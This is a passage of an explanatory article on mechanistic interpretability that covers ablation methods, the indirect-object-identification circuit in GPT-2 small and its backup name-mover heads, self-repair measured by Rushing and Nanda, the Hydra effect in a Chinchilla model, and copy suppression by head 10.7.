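# Backup heads, self-repair and the size of circuits found in language models

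## What is a circuit, and how is one tested by ablation?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and scores every token in its vocabulary (a word or a fragment of one) as the possible next token. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of similar layers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which internal parts of such a network produce a given behaviour, and how. They typically produce a circuit, a small subset of the model's parts and the connections between them that they claim carries out one narrow task.

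Researchers usually test such a claim by ablation, which means switching off a part of the model, running the model again and measuring how much worse its output is. Other parts often change their own output in response and make up some of the loss, an effect called self-repair. If a spare part takes over whenever the usual one is missing, it is unclear whether the spare belongs in the circuit, and therefore how large the circuit is. To make that question precise, we have to start with how a transformer adds up the outputs of its parts.

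### The residual stream

A transformer begins by turning each token of the input into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer then computes another vector for each token and adds it to what is already there. This running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the channel through which all layers communicate, because each layer takes its input from the total and whatever it adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

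Attention heads and MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons, plain two-layer networks) do the adding. Attention heads move information from one token's position to another's, while MLP layers transform the vector at each position separately. The heads within a layer run in parallel, and the attention layer's output is the sum of theirs. GPT-2 small, a 117-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads in all.

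After the last layer, the model divides the total by a number proportional to its overall size and multiplies the result by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives the logits, one raw score per token, which a final step converts into probabilities. The rescaling (LayerNorm in GPT-2, the simpler RMSNorm in many later models) makes it harder to separate the components' contributions to the logits, because the divisor depends on every component. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) holds the divisor fixed, which makes the logits linear in the outputs of the layers. Each token's logit is then a sum in which each head and each MLP layer has its own positive or negative term.

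### The Mary and John task

To find a circuit, researchers need a behaviour narrow enough to score. The best-studied one comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which examines how GPT-2 small continues an unfinished sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, and the natural wrong one is "John", the subject. The paper calls this task indirect object identification (IOI) and generates its sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. IOI is still a standard test, and is one of the four tasks in *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods.

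The main measure of success is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 sentences, Wang and colleagues found a mean difference of 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name over the wrong one. The right name had a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3 percent of cases. Its average probability was 49 percent, because most of the remaining probability went to tokens other than the two names.

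Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the logit difference to that probability and other metrics. A component that raises the logits of both names equally leaves the difference unchanged, and the difference is nearly linear in the residual stream, so contributions from different heads add up. They also warn that the difference can grow because the wrong answer's logit has fallen, even if the right answer's has not risen, so they advise looking at the two logits separately as well.

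### Nodes, edges and size

Each component takes its input from a running total to which all earlier components have added, so one can draw the whole model as a graph whose nodes are heads and MLP layers. An edge runs from a component to each later component whose input includes its output, so edges connect distant layers as well as neighbouring ones (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023, *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*). A circuit is a subgraph that researchers consider responsible for one behaviour.

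The IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues contains 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, or 18 percent. They also count each head at each token position as a separate node, and by that count the circuit contains 1.1 percent of the nodes. Neither figure includes the MLP layers, because Wang and colleagues left them all running.

Counting edges gives different numbers from counting nodes, so a circuit's size means very little without its unit. Conmy and colleagues divide GPT-2 small into about 32,000 edges, and their search algorithm, ACDC, kept 68 of them for a task that involves completing a year with a later one. Removing one of a head's connections lowers a circuit's edge count but not its node count. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) put both kinds of circuit on one scale in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, which covers a competition between circuit-finding methods. They measure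 size as a percentage of all possible edges. Including a node counts as including all its outgoing edges, and including half of a node's dimensions counts as including half of those edges.

### Switching a component off

Ablating a head means overwriting its output during a run so that the output no longer carries the head's information about the input. Researchers usually replace the output in one of three ways.

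| Ablation | What replaces the head's output | Example on the Mary and John sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | The head adds nothing to the residual stream |
| Mean | The head's average output over many sentences | The head adds its average over sentences of the same form with random names |
| Resample | The head's output on another sentence | The head adds what it added on "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to" |

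Zero is an arbitrary replacement for a head's output, and later components may depend on the head's average output as a kind of constant. Wang and colleagues suspected this and found the results of zero ablation noisy, so they used mean ablation instead. They averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, which therefore have no right answer, and took a separate average for each template to preserve the sentence's grammar while removing the names' identities. Resample ablation has the added advantage of using a replacement value that the head actually produces on some input.

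Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) stress in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that mean and resample ablation delete only what varies across the chosen sentences and leave what is constant. The choice of reference sentences is therefore part of the definition of the task, and they found that circuit scores are highly sensitive to choices of this sort. They also distinguish ablating a node, which sends the replacement to every later component, from ablating an edge, which sends it to only one.

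Resample ablation damages an intact run, an approach Heimersheim and Nanda call noising. The experimenter runs the model on the Mary and John sentence, inserts one head's output from a corrupted sentence, and checks whether "Mary" loses its lead. This tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour. Denoising tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. The experimenter runs the model on the corrupted sentence, inserts one head's output from the intact run, and checks whether "Mary" regains its lead. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models (networks that score a language model's answers), still offers both under these names and with the same interpretation.

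Noising and denoising can identify different components. Heimersheim and Nanda show this with a toy circuit in which components A and B feed a third, C. If C needs both A and B, noising either one breaks the output, so noising finds them both. Denoising A alone does not restore the output, because B is still corrupted. If either A or B is enough for C, noising one of them has no effect while the other is intact, so an experimenter who damages intact runs one component at a time would conclude that neither matters. Denoising finds both in this case, since restoring either one restores the output. Real models contain arrangements close to this second case, and the backup heads of GPT-2 small are the best-known example.

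### Direct effect, total effect and self-repair

Ablating a head changes the output in two ways. It removes the head's own entry from the sum, and it changes the input to every later component that used the head's output, which may change what those components add. McGrath and colleagues separate these effects with definitions from causal inference. The direct effect is the change in the logit when one replaces the head's output but holds every other component at its value from the intact run. The total effect is the change when one makes the same replacement and lets all later components respond.

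*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) uses "direct effect" for the head's contribution itself, which is the head's output multiplied by the row of the output matrix for the correct token. The two usages agree apart from the sign. If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and about nothing after ablation, the direct change is about −0.5.

One would expect the total loss to be at least as large as the direct loss, because removing a useful head should also deprive later components of something they need. When the total loss turns out smaller, later parts of the model must have offset some of it. Rushing and Nanda define the amount as

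self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit after the ablation and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. In their example a head has a direct effect of 0.5, so ablating it should cost 0.5. The logit in fact falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, which means that later changes have made good three fifths of the loss.

If the logit had fallen by the full 0.5, self-repair would have been zero. If it had risen by 0.1, self-repair would have been 0.6, more than the head originally contributed. A fall of 0.7 would give −0.2, which Rushing and Nanda do not count as repair. It is breakage, in which later components do worse without the head. The signs reverse for a head that lowers the correct token's logit. If its direct effect is −0.5 and removing it raises the logit by only 0.2, the formula gives 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. Here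 the negative number does indicate repair, because the later changes have moved the logit back towards its original value.

Δlogit compares one token's logit in two runs, before and after the ablation, whereas the logit difference in the IOI task compares two tokens' logits within one run. Rushing and Nanda sometimes call Δlogit a "logit difference", so their figures are easy to misread when compared with those of Wang and colleagues. Rushing and Nanda's formula gives only a net amount, so it does not identify which later component responded. Some of the offset can come from the divisor in the final rescaling, without a change in any head or MLP layer.

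### Three criteria for a whole circuit

Self-repair concerns what happens when one part of a model is removed, but researchers test a circuit by ablating everything outside it. Wang and colleagues write M for the full model and C for the circuit. F(C) is the average logit difference on IOI sentences when the circuit runs and every other head's output is replaced by its mean. C∖K is the circuit after a further set of components K is ablated, and M∖K is the full model after the same ablation. They propose three criteria for judging a circuit.

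Faithfulness requires the circuit alone to perform like the model, so that

|F(M) − F(C)|

is small. For their IOI circuit the gap was 0.46 against a full score of 3.56, so the circuit retained 87 percent of the logit difference. Mueller and colleagues prefer a ratio. They take the circuit's score minus the score with all components ablated, and divide it by the model's score minus that same baseline. A value of 1 means that circuit and model agree, and 0 that the circuit recovers nothing. The ratio can exceed 1, because some heads push against the right answer and a circuit that omits them can outscore the whole model. Whether that is good or bad depends on whether one wants the parts that help with the task or an account of everything the model does. Mueller and colleagues therefore report two figures, one that rewards high scores and one that penalises any departure from 1, and they compute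 each over a range of circuit sizes.

Faithfulness has a blind spot, which Wang and colleagues illustrate with an imaginary model containing two identical and separate sub-circuits, C₁ and C₂, either of which can do the task alone. C₁ by itself is perfectly faithful, yet it is half of the mechanism. Completeness is meant to catch this. It requires that for every set K of components in C,

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

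is small, so that circuit and model still match after losing the same parts. If C₁ is the proposed circuit and K is all of C₁, the circuit has nothing left, whereas the model carries on with C₂, and the gap is large. In practice nobody can check every K. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tried random sets, whole classes of heads, and sets that a greedy search had assembled to make the gap as large as possible.

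Minimality guards against padding. For every component v in C there must be some set K of other components in C for which

|F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)|

is large. In words, v has to make a difference once K is gone. The set K is there for the sake of redundant parts. Take the circuit that contains both C₁ and C₂, and let v be a component of C₁. Removing v alone changes nothing, because C₂ still does the task. Remove C₂ first, and the loss of v destroys the performance that remained. So v counts as needed, and by the same argument so does every other component of either sub-circuit.

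A circuit can be minimal in this sense without being the smallest one that does the task, and Heimersheim and Nanda note that researchers typically don't claim to have found the smallest. In the imaginary model, C₁ alone is faithful and minimal, but so is the circuit made of C₁ and C₂ together, which is twice the size. Completeness is the only reason to prefer the larger circuit.

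## What happened when GPT-2 small lost its name-mover heads?

GPT-2 small hardly got worse at the task. When Wang and colleagues ablated the three heads that normally copy "Mary" to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent. Other heads had taken over most of the copying, and the researchers added eight of them to the circuit as "backup name-mover heads". Those eight make up almost a third of the circuit's 26 heads, so how they were chosen matters.

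### The 26 heads

The circuit finds the names in the sentence, discards any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. Wang and colleagues sort its heads into seven classes. A label such as 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, and both counts start at zero, so the last layer is layer 11.

| Class | Heads | Job in the Mary and John sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
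| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal a repeat |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Produce the same signal with the help of the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Pass the signal to the end of the sentence, which steers the name-movers away from "John" |
| Name-mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
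| Negative name-mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup name-mover heads | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Raise the logit of "Mary" when the name-movers are gone |

The S-inhibition heads transmit which name occurred twice and where it first appeared. Wang and colleagues tested each signal separately by replacing these heads' outputs with their outputs on altered sentences. When only the position was reversed, the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now preferred "John". Reversing only the name lowered it to 1.77. The name-movers therefore avoid "John" mostly because of its position.

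### How path patching found the name-movers

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits using path patching, a method they introduced that changes what one head sends along one route and leaves the other routes alone. To test a head's direct route to the output, they ran the model on an IOI sentence and on a matching sentence with three unrelated names, and stored every head's output from both runs. They then reran the IOI sentence, replacing the chosen head's output with its output from the other sentence and freezing all other heads at their original IOI values. If the logit difference dropped, the head had been raising "Mary" over "John" without the help of any later head.

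The MLP layers and the final rescaling could still change in response during this test, so the result approximates a direct effect.

Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered the logit difference a lot, and patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it. The three heads that lowered it had an average attention probability of 0.59 on "Mary", and the more they attended to a name, the more they raised its logit (correlation above 0.81).

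Wang and colleagues also tested whether these heads copy names in general. They took the vector for a name after the first MLP layer, multiplied it by a head's output weights and looked at which tokens ranked highest. The name was among the top five in more than 95 percent of cases for all three heads, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. When the sign of the weights was reversed, the two negative heads passed the same test in 98 percent of cases, compared with 12 percent for an average head. Wang and colleagues speculate that these two heads hedge the prediction, which would limit the penalty during training when the model is wrong.

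### The knockout

Most classes in the circuit contain several heads that do roughly the same thing, so the first search might have missed some name-movers. To check, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated all three known name-movers at once. The logit difference fell 5 percent from 3.56, a loss of about 0.18. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the knockout in *Conditional Co-Ablation* and measured a somewhat larger fall, from 2.57 to 2.29.

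Wang and colleagues then ran path patching again with the three heads still ablated. Heads that had promoted "Mary" only slightly in the intact model now promoted it the most. Of the two negative name-movers, one suppressed "Mary" less than before, and the other, 10.7, now promoted it. Some of the recovery therefore came from weaker suppression, which doesn't require any new head to start moving names.

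The second search also picked out some S-inhibition heads, which already had their own class. From the rest, Wang and colleagues kept the eight heads whose effect on the logit difference exceeded 2 percent.

### What the eight heads do in the intact model

Only four of the eight backup heads, 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10, act like weak name-movers, attending to "Mary" and copying it. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to "Mary" and the first "John" and copy both, which has little effect on the difference between the two names' logits. Head 11.2 attends more to the first "John" and mostly raises that name's logit. Head 9.7 attends to the second "John". Wang and colleagues describe 9.7 in their main text as a head that seems to track and copy the subjects of clauses, and in their appendix as one that "writes negatively". The two descriptions are compatible if "negatively" refers to the logit difference,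 since copying "John" lowers it.

Gong and colleagues found that the eight heads together already contributed 0.57 directly to the logit difference in the intact model, and that this rose to 1.68 after the name-movers were ablated. When they ablated the name-movers but held the eight heads at their intact outputs, the logit difference fell by 0.57 more than when they ablated the name-movers alone. So at least some of the eight heads respond to the ablation, and their response limits the fall in logit difference.

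Not all of the backup heads can be changing their output in response to the ablation, though. Heads 9.0 and 9.7 are in the same layer as name-movers 9.6 and 9.9, and the third name-mover, 10.0, is one layer later, so ablating the three doesn't change the input or output of 9.0 and 9.7. Later MLP layers and the final rescaling can still treat that output differently, and path patching includes both effects in its measurement. If a backup head is one that starts doing a job when the primary heads are gone, these two fit that definition poorly. The four backups in layer 10 can respond to the loss of 9.6 and 9.9 but not of 10.0. Only 11.2 and 11.9 can respond to the loss of all three.

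In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) gradually weakened the signal from heads 9.6 and 9.9 and measured how ten heads in later layers responded. Seven of the ten responded linearly, giving the right answer more support (or less opposition) as the signal faded. Backups 10.1 and 10.6 showed no reliable response. However, all ten heads responded linearly under a second way of setting the reference values, so the evidence for no longer counting those two as backups is not firm. They also count 11.6 as a backup head, although it is not one of the original eight.

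They claim more broadly that the seven heads already counteract the name-movers in the intact model, and that ablation only releases this opposition. If that is right, "backup" is a misleading word for these heads, because they don't switch on when the name-movers are ablated. But a test on ten heads in one small model can't establish this for self-repair in general, and Ahmad and colleagues say their results don't rule out heads that do activate only after an ablation.

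### Why eight?

Wang and colleagues say they chose the cut-off arbitrarily. The circuit would have 18 heads without the backups and 22 with only the four backups that resemble name-movers. A cut-off below 2 percent could have raised the total above 26.

Their minimality test indicates how much each backup contributes. Here they removed heads from the isolated circuit one after another. With 9.9 and 10.0 gone the logit difference stood at 1.91. Removing 9.6 as well raised it to 2.11, so by that stage the circuit did better without its last name-mover. They went on to remove six of the backups:

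| Backup head removed | Logit difference before | Logit difference after |
|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | 2.11 | 1.88 |
| 10.6 | 1.88 | 1.65 |
| 10.2 | 1.65 | 1.49 |
| 10.1 | 1.49 | 1.37 |
| 11.2 | 1.37 | 0.95 |
| 9.7 | 0.95 | 0.81 |

Head 11.2 produces the biggest step, even though it favours "John" in the intact model, so its behaviour before the knockout is a poor guide to its value afterwards. The order of removal affects these figures, so they are not a ranking. For 9.0 and 11.9, Wang and colleagues had to look for a different set of prior removals, and even then each head contributed only 0.04, or about 1 percent of the full model's score.

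They add that the exact choice of backup heads doesn't significantly change the circuit's behaviour. That is reassuring about the mechanism, but it means we can't use the circuit's behaviour to determine whether six, eight or ten backups is the right number. The figure of 26 heads, which researchers often quote as the size of the IOI circuit, therefore depends partly on a convention about how many backups to count.

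### Backup heads have other jobs

Rushing and Nanda ran GPT-2 small on a broader range of text and found cases in which the backup heads move names with nothing ablated, so they aren't only backups. The original work had hints of this too. Wang and colleagues fed the model random tokens followed by an exact repeat, and most of the name-movers and backups helped to predict the next token.

Rushing and Nanda also gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name-movers receive, which amounts to zero-ablating every head and MLP layer in between. The backups then began to move names, which suggests that they always have the ability but normally lack the right input. On their reading, something in the residual stream indicates that a name needs moving, and the name-movers usually respond to it first and remove it. They describe the name-movers as sitting in earlier layers than the backups.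 That is not true of 9.0 and 9.7, so the account can't explain why those two are on the list of backups.

A head's weights give separate evidence of what it can do. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) presents a method for classifying heads from their weights alone. In GPT-2 small, the method identified all three name-movers as heads that copy names and both negative name-movers as heads that suppress them. In the larger GPT-2 medium, it found the mover heads of a published circuit and 31 other heads that copy names. Evidently, many more heads can copy names than any one circuit uses.

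So whether a head counts as primary or backup depends on the task. Head 10.10 is a backup for sentences like the Mary and John one, and may well be a primary head for other text. In a footnote, Wang and colleagues say they think training is unlikely to preserve perfectly redundant parts, but parts with distinct uses across all the training data can look redundant on a very narrow range of text, such as sentences built from fifteen templates.

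### Backup heads in other models and tasks

The original eight backup heads are still the standard example, and Gong and colleagues used them as the known backups when they scored their search method in 2026. Wang and colleagues took a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium and found that a small set of heads again affects the logits directly, though not all of them attend to the two names. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reproduced the IOI circuit in GPT-2 medium. The circuit there has mover heads and one active negative mover, 19.1, which lowers the logit of the subject's name in particular, whereas the negative heads of GPT-2 small attend to all the names.

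For other tasks, the evidence concerns groups of heads. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that mean-ablating the five strongest induction heads in each of several models removed between 3.6 and 63.7 percent of the gain from induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. The loss was only 4.7 percent in GPT-2 medium and 3.6 percent in GPT-2 large, so other heads in those two models must be able to perform induction. But we can't tell from a small loss whether those heads were already doing so or started only after the ablation. Wang and colleagues could tell for the name-movers only because they measured individual heads before and after the knockout.

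## How widespread and how complete is self-repair?

Wang and colleagues found backup heads in one small model and on one kind of sentence, so the effect may have been specific to that case. Later, McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers of a model about sixty times the size of GPT-2 small, and Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads in several models on ordinary text. Both studies found that, in much of the network, later components compensate for part of what the ablation removes, but on average not all of it.

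### Whole layers and the Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family of language models. Their 1,209 prompts come from Counterfact, a dataset of factual statements, and each stops just before the answer, as in "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They scored the model by the logit of its top-ranked token minus the average logit over the whole vocabulary, so that an equal shift in every logit would not count as an effect.

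They measured the direct and total effects of each attention layer and each MLP layer. They used resample ablation at the last token to measure the total effect, and averaged over 15 other prompts because single replacements gave noisy results.

For most prompts and layers, the direct effect was larger than the total effect, even though one would expect a useful layer's total effect to be at least as large as its direct effect. The two measures had little correlation except in the late layers. Early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect, which makes sense for layers whose output is used by later ones. It was more puzzling that some layers contributed a lot to the logit, yet removing them changed it little.

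McGrath and colleagues measured every layer's direct effect again after each ablation. In one example, when they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed substantially more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Several MLP layers that had been lowering the logit now lowered it less. They named the later attention layer's increased contribution the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when it lost one.

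They define the compensatory effect (CE) of an ablation as the sum of all these later changes:

CE = Σ ΔDE(later attention layers) + Σ ΔDE(later MLP layers)

Here ΔDE is a later layer's direct effect after the ablation minus its direct effect in the intact model. Suppose the ablated layer added 1.0 to the logit. If a later attention layer's direct effect goes from 0.2 to 0.6 and a later MLP layer's goes from −0.5 to −0.2, CE is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, and the logit falls by only 0.3. CE is the same as self-repair in Rushing and Nanda's formula, except that theirs also includes the contribution of the final rescaling.

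For each attention layer, McGrath and colleagues plotted the compensatory effect against the direct effect, with one point per prompt, and fitted a straight line. The variance explained by this line peaked at 92 percent at layer 23 of 32. It measures how predictable the compensation is, not what share of the ablated layer's contribution the later layers restored. The slope measures that share, and it was below one at every layer past layer 13. In the middle layers, where the response was strongest, later layers restored about 70 percent of the lost logit.

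The 92 percent figure does not measure backup heads either. When McGrath and colleagues ablated layer 23, almost all of the response came from MLP layers that had been suppressing the top token and now suppressed it less. Later attention layers played a considerably larger part when the researchers ablated earlier layers.

An attention layer can contribute more to the answer's logit after an ablation without containing a backup head. Its contribution also rises if a head that was lowering the logit now lowers it less, as one of the negative name-movers did in GPT-2 small. McGrath and colleagues accept that whole layers are probably too coarse a unit. They also leave open whether the later attention layer restores only the logit or also replaces information that other layers would have used.

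### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda addressed the first of these problems by ablating one head at a time. For Pythia-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters, they used a million tokens of the Pile, the text collection it was trained on. They used resample ablation, which replaces a head's output with its output on unrelated text, here also taken from the Pile. They scored the token that actually came next, whereas McGrath and colleagues scored the model's first choice.

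Their main plot has one point per head, averaged over all tokens. The horizontal position is the head's direct effect, and the vertical position is the change in the correct token's logit when they ablate the head. If nothing compensated, the points would fall on the diagonal y = −x. For a head with a positive direct effect, one can read the plot as follows.

| Position of the point | Effect of the ablation on the logit | Interpretation |
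|---|---|---|
| Below the diagonal | Falls by more than the direct effect | Later components do worse without the head |
| On the diagonal | Falls by the direct effect | No self-repair |
| Between the diagonal and the horizontal axis | Falls by less than the direct effect | Partial self-repair |
| On the horizontal axis | No change | Complete self-repair |
| Above the horizontal axis | Rises | Overcorrection |

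Many of Pythia-1B's heads lie between the diagonal and the axis. Some of them are in the last layer, which is surprising because no later attention or MLP layer could compensate for them. Pythia runs each layer's attention and MLP in parallel, so even the last MLP doesn't receive these heads' output, and only the final rescaling can respond to their loss.

Most heads contribute much to the logits on only a small share of tokens, so an average over a million tokens can hide what a head does. Rushing and Nanda therefore repeated the measurement on the 2 percent of tokens where each head had its highest direct effect, about 20,000 tokens per head for Pythia-1B. Many heads in the later layers of Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models showed self-repair on these tokens. This is good evidence that self-repair isn't confined to hand-written sentences or to whole-layer ablations, but it describes the tokens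 where a head contributes most rather than typical text.

The amount of repair varied widely, both between heads and between tokens for the same head. Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 individual tokens for each of four hand-picked heads in Pythia-410M. Heads 22.11 and 20.6 showed self-repair on average. On some tokens, though, later components restored almost nothing, and on others they restored more than the head had contributed, so the model did better without it. Heads 23.1 and 20.14 showed no clear relation between the direct effect and the change in the logit. Because head 20.14 has substantial direct effects, Rushing and Nanda suggest that later components may compensate for it almost completely.

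They had suspected that ablating whole layers was too drastic, and that smaller ablations might give a cleaner pattern. They found none, and say a simple rule such as 70 percent repair for all late heads is plainly false. The 70 percent from the Chinchilla study is therefore best read as an average for the middle layers of one model on factual prompts.

Rushing and Nanda give no overall percentage of their own, with good reason, because a few tokens with small direct effects can dominate an average. If a head contributes 0.01 to a token's logit and the logit rises by 0.29 after the ablation, self-repair is 0.30, or 3,000 percent of the direct effect. When they estimated how much the final rescaling contributes, they limited each token's fraction to between 0 and 100 percent, but this makes the average ambiguous. An average of 30 percent could mean that each token had 30 percent repair, or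 that 30 percent of tokens had complete repair and the rest had none.

Both studies also read a component's contribution directly from its output. Ahmad and colleagues argue that this method becomes less reliable the further a component is from the end of the model, and that this is why every compensating component found so far is in a late layer. If they are right, the concentration of self-repair in later layers is partly a product of the measurement, and the lack of reported cases in early layers is not evidence that there are none.

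### Does partial repair hide important components?

Rushing and Nanda think the incompleteness of self-repair is fairly good news for people looking for circuits. A circuit search only has to decide whether each component belongs in the circuit, so it doesn't need the exact size of each effect. They also describe components' importance as extremely heavy-tailed, meaning that a few components matter a great deal and most hardly matter.

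Suppose five heads each contribute 1.0 to the logit and the others each contribute less than 0.05. If later components restore 70 percent of each loss, ablating one of the five still lowers the logit by 0.3, at least six times as much as ablating any of the others. An ablation search therefore finds the same five heads with or without self-repair. McGrath and colleagues similarly point out that automated ablation still gives some signal because compensation is usually below 100 percent.

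This argument is weaker for heads near the cut-off, as Rushing and Nanda acknowledge. Suppose a head contributes 0.2 to the metric, and a search keeps any head whose ablation lowers the metric by at least 0.1. With 30 percent repair, ablating the head lowers the metric by 0.14 and the search keeps it, but with 70 percent repair the drop is only 0.06 and the search leaves it out. Self-repair may not affect whether the search finds a circuit's main heads, but it can change the size of the circuit, which depends heavily on how many borderline heads the search keeps.

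McGrath and colleagues suggest that more important components are more likely to be robust to ablation. If so, self-repair would shrink the largest effects most and flatten the tail that the argument relies on.

Rushing and Nanda's other exception is a narrow task on which repair is nearly lossless, and the name-movers of GPT-2 small are a clear case. Gong and colleagues report both direct effects and ablation results for the IOI task, and from their totals one can work out averages per head:

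| Average per head | 3 name-movers | 8 backup heads | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution to the logit difference | 0.84 | 0.07 | 12 to 1 |
| Loss when only that head is ablated | 0.10 | 0.05 | 2 to 1 |

The direct contributions are heavy-tailed, as Rushing and Nanda would expect, but the difference between heads almost disappears when their effects are measured by ablation. A search that ablates one head at a time could easily rank a name-mover alongside many minor heads. Ablating all eleven heads together caused a loss of 1.30, nearly twice the sum of the eleven separate losses, 0.67.

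Gong and colleagues' figures also show where the compensation came from. Ablating the three name-movers removed 2.52 of direct contribution to the logit difference. The eight backup heads raised their own contribution by 1.11. The other 133 heads had opposed the right answer on balance, but their combined contribution rose by 1.16, from −0.77 to 0.39. So the heads that Wang and colleagues labelled as backups supplied only about half of the compensation from heads. Some of the rest presumably came from the two negative name-movers, which are in the IOI circuit but aren't labelled as backups, though the totals don't show how much.

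*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026), a paper on how redundancy distorts measures of importance, has a more extreme example from a sorting task. It compares ablating a class of components one at a time with ablating them together, across ten random seeds. Accuracy fell by an average of 3.1 percentage points in single ablations and 43.8 in joint ones. With one seed, removing a single component raised accuracy by half a percentage point on average, while removing all of them lowered it from 73 percent to zero.

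Accuracy is less sensitive than a logit, because an answer stays correct until another answer's logit overtakes it. This alone can make single ablations look harmless, so the result doesn't establish that any component changed its output in response to an ablation. Even so, it shows that a list of single-ablation effects can miss nearly everything that matters on a narrow task.

### Induction heads and previous-token heads

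Rushing and Nanda report anecdotally that induction heads and previous-token heads don't seem to get repaired. They speculate that these heads do such basic work that the model always relies on them. Researchers have since ablated such heads in several models, and the observation has not proved reliable as a general rule.

For induction heads, the extent of self-repair differs between models. In GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large, as noted earlier, ablating the five strongest heads removed less than 5 percent of the gain from repeated text. But *The Communication Map of a Transformer* reports a loss of 60.8 percent in GPT-2 small and 41.3 percent in Pythia-2.8B, so nothing fully replaced the five heads in those models.

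The larger Llama-3.1-8B falls somewhere in between. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that ablating one induction head had minimal impact on the model's ability to detect patterns across ten examples, but ablating more than three effectively disabled that ability.

The evidence on previous-token heads comes mainly from head 4.11 of GPT-2 small, which is also in the IOI circuit. Ablating it destroyed only 1.9 percent of the gain from repetition, although *The Communication Map of a Transformer* ranks it, based on the weights, as the strongest source of input for the attention of every induction head. The same paper places 4.11 in a closely connected group of 30 heads, five of which are the induction heads. Ablating the remaining 24 destroyed 13.5 percent of the gain, but ablating them together with 4.11 destroyed 72.9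 percent. Either 4.11 or some of the 24 can evidently sustain most of the behaviour without the other.

These experiments measure what the whole model can still do, whereas Rushing and Nanda's formula measures only the repair of direct effects. A previous-token head acts mainly by passing information to later heads, so it may have little direct effect to restore. Other heads could replace it completely without the formula measuring this as repair. Rushing and Nanda call the restriction to direct effects a strong limitation of their work. Their remark could be correct for direct effects even though the behaviour survives.

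*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) measures how later components respond when ten retrieval heads are removed from Pythia-410M one at a time. Retrieval heads fetch information from earlier in the text, which is closely related to induction. As more of them were removed, the net response of the backup heads grew, and copy suppression by other heads fell almost to zero. The paper also reports repair in models from the OPT and Llama families, but the ablations removed different amounts of contribution in each model, so the sizes of the repair aren't comparable. Gong and colleagues found candidate backups for induction heads in eight models outside the GPT-2 family. None of these papers gives a comparable measurement of later components before and after previous-token heads are ablated.

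## What causes the compensation?

A later component can offset an ablation by supporting the right answer more or by opposing it less. The final rescaling can also raise a logit even when no later component changes its output. Researchers have found all three effects, which affect circuit size differently. The rescaling isn't a node, but a head that takes over a missing head's job is a candidate for a new one. A head or MLP layer that only stops opposing the answer was already affecting the output in the intact model, so if it belongs in the circuit, it is a negative node.

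### Copy suppression and recruited heads

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) traces part of the repair in GPT-2 small to head 10.7, one of the two negative name-movers. On ordinary text, this head mostly counteracts the model's tendency to repeat words that have already appeared. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again. Head 10.7 responds to that prediction by attending back to "love" in the prompt and lowering its logit, which makes "war" more likely. McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression. When they deleted everything the head does except copy suppression, 76.9 percent of its effect on the model's predictions remained.

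The head's weights support the same explanation. For 95.72 percent of tokens in the vocabulary, a prediction of the token makes the head attend to that token more than to any other. For 84.70 percent, when the head attends to the token, that token's logit is among the ten that the head lowers most.

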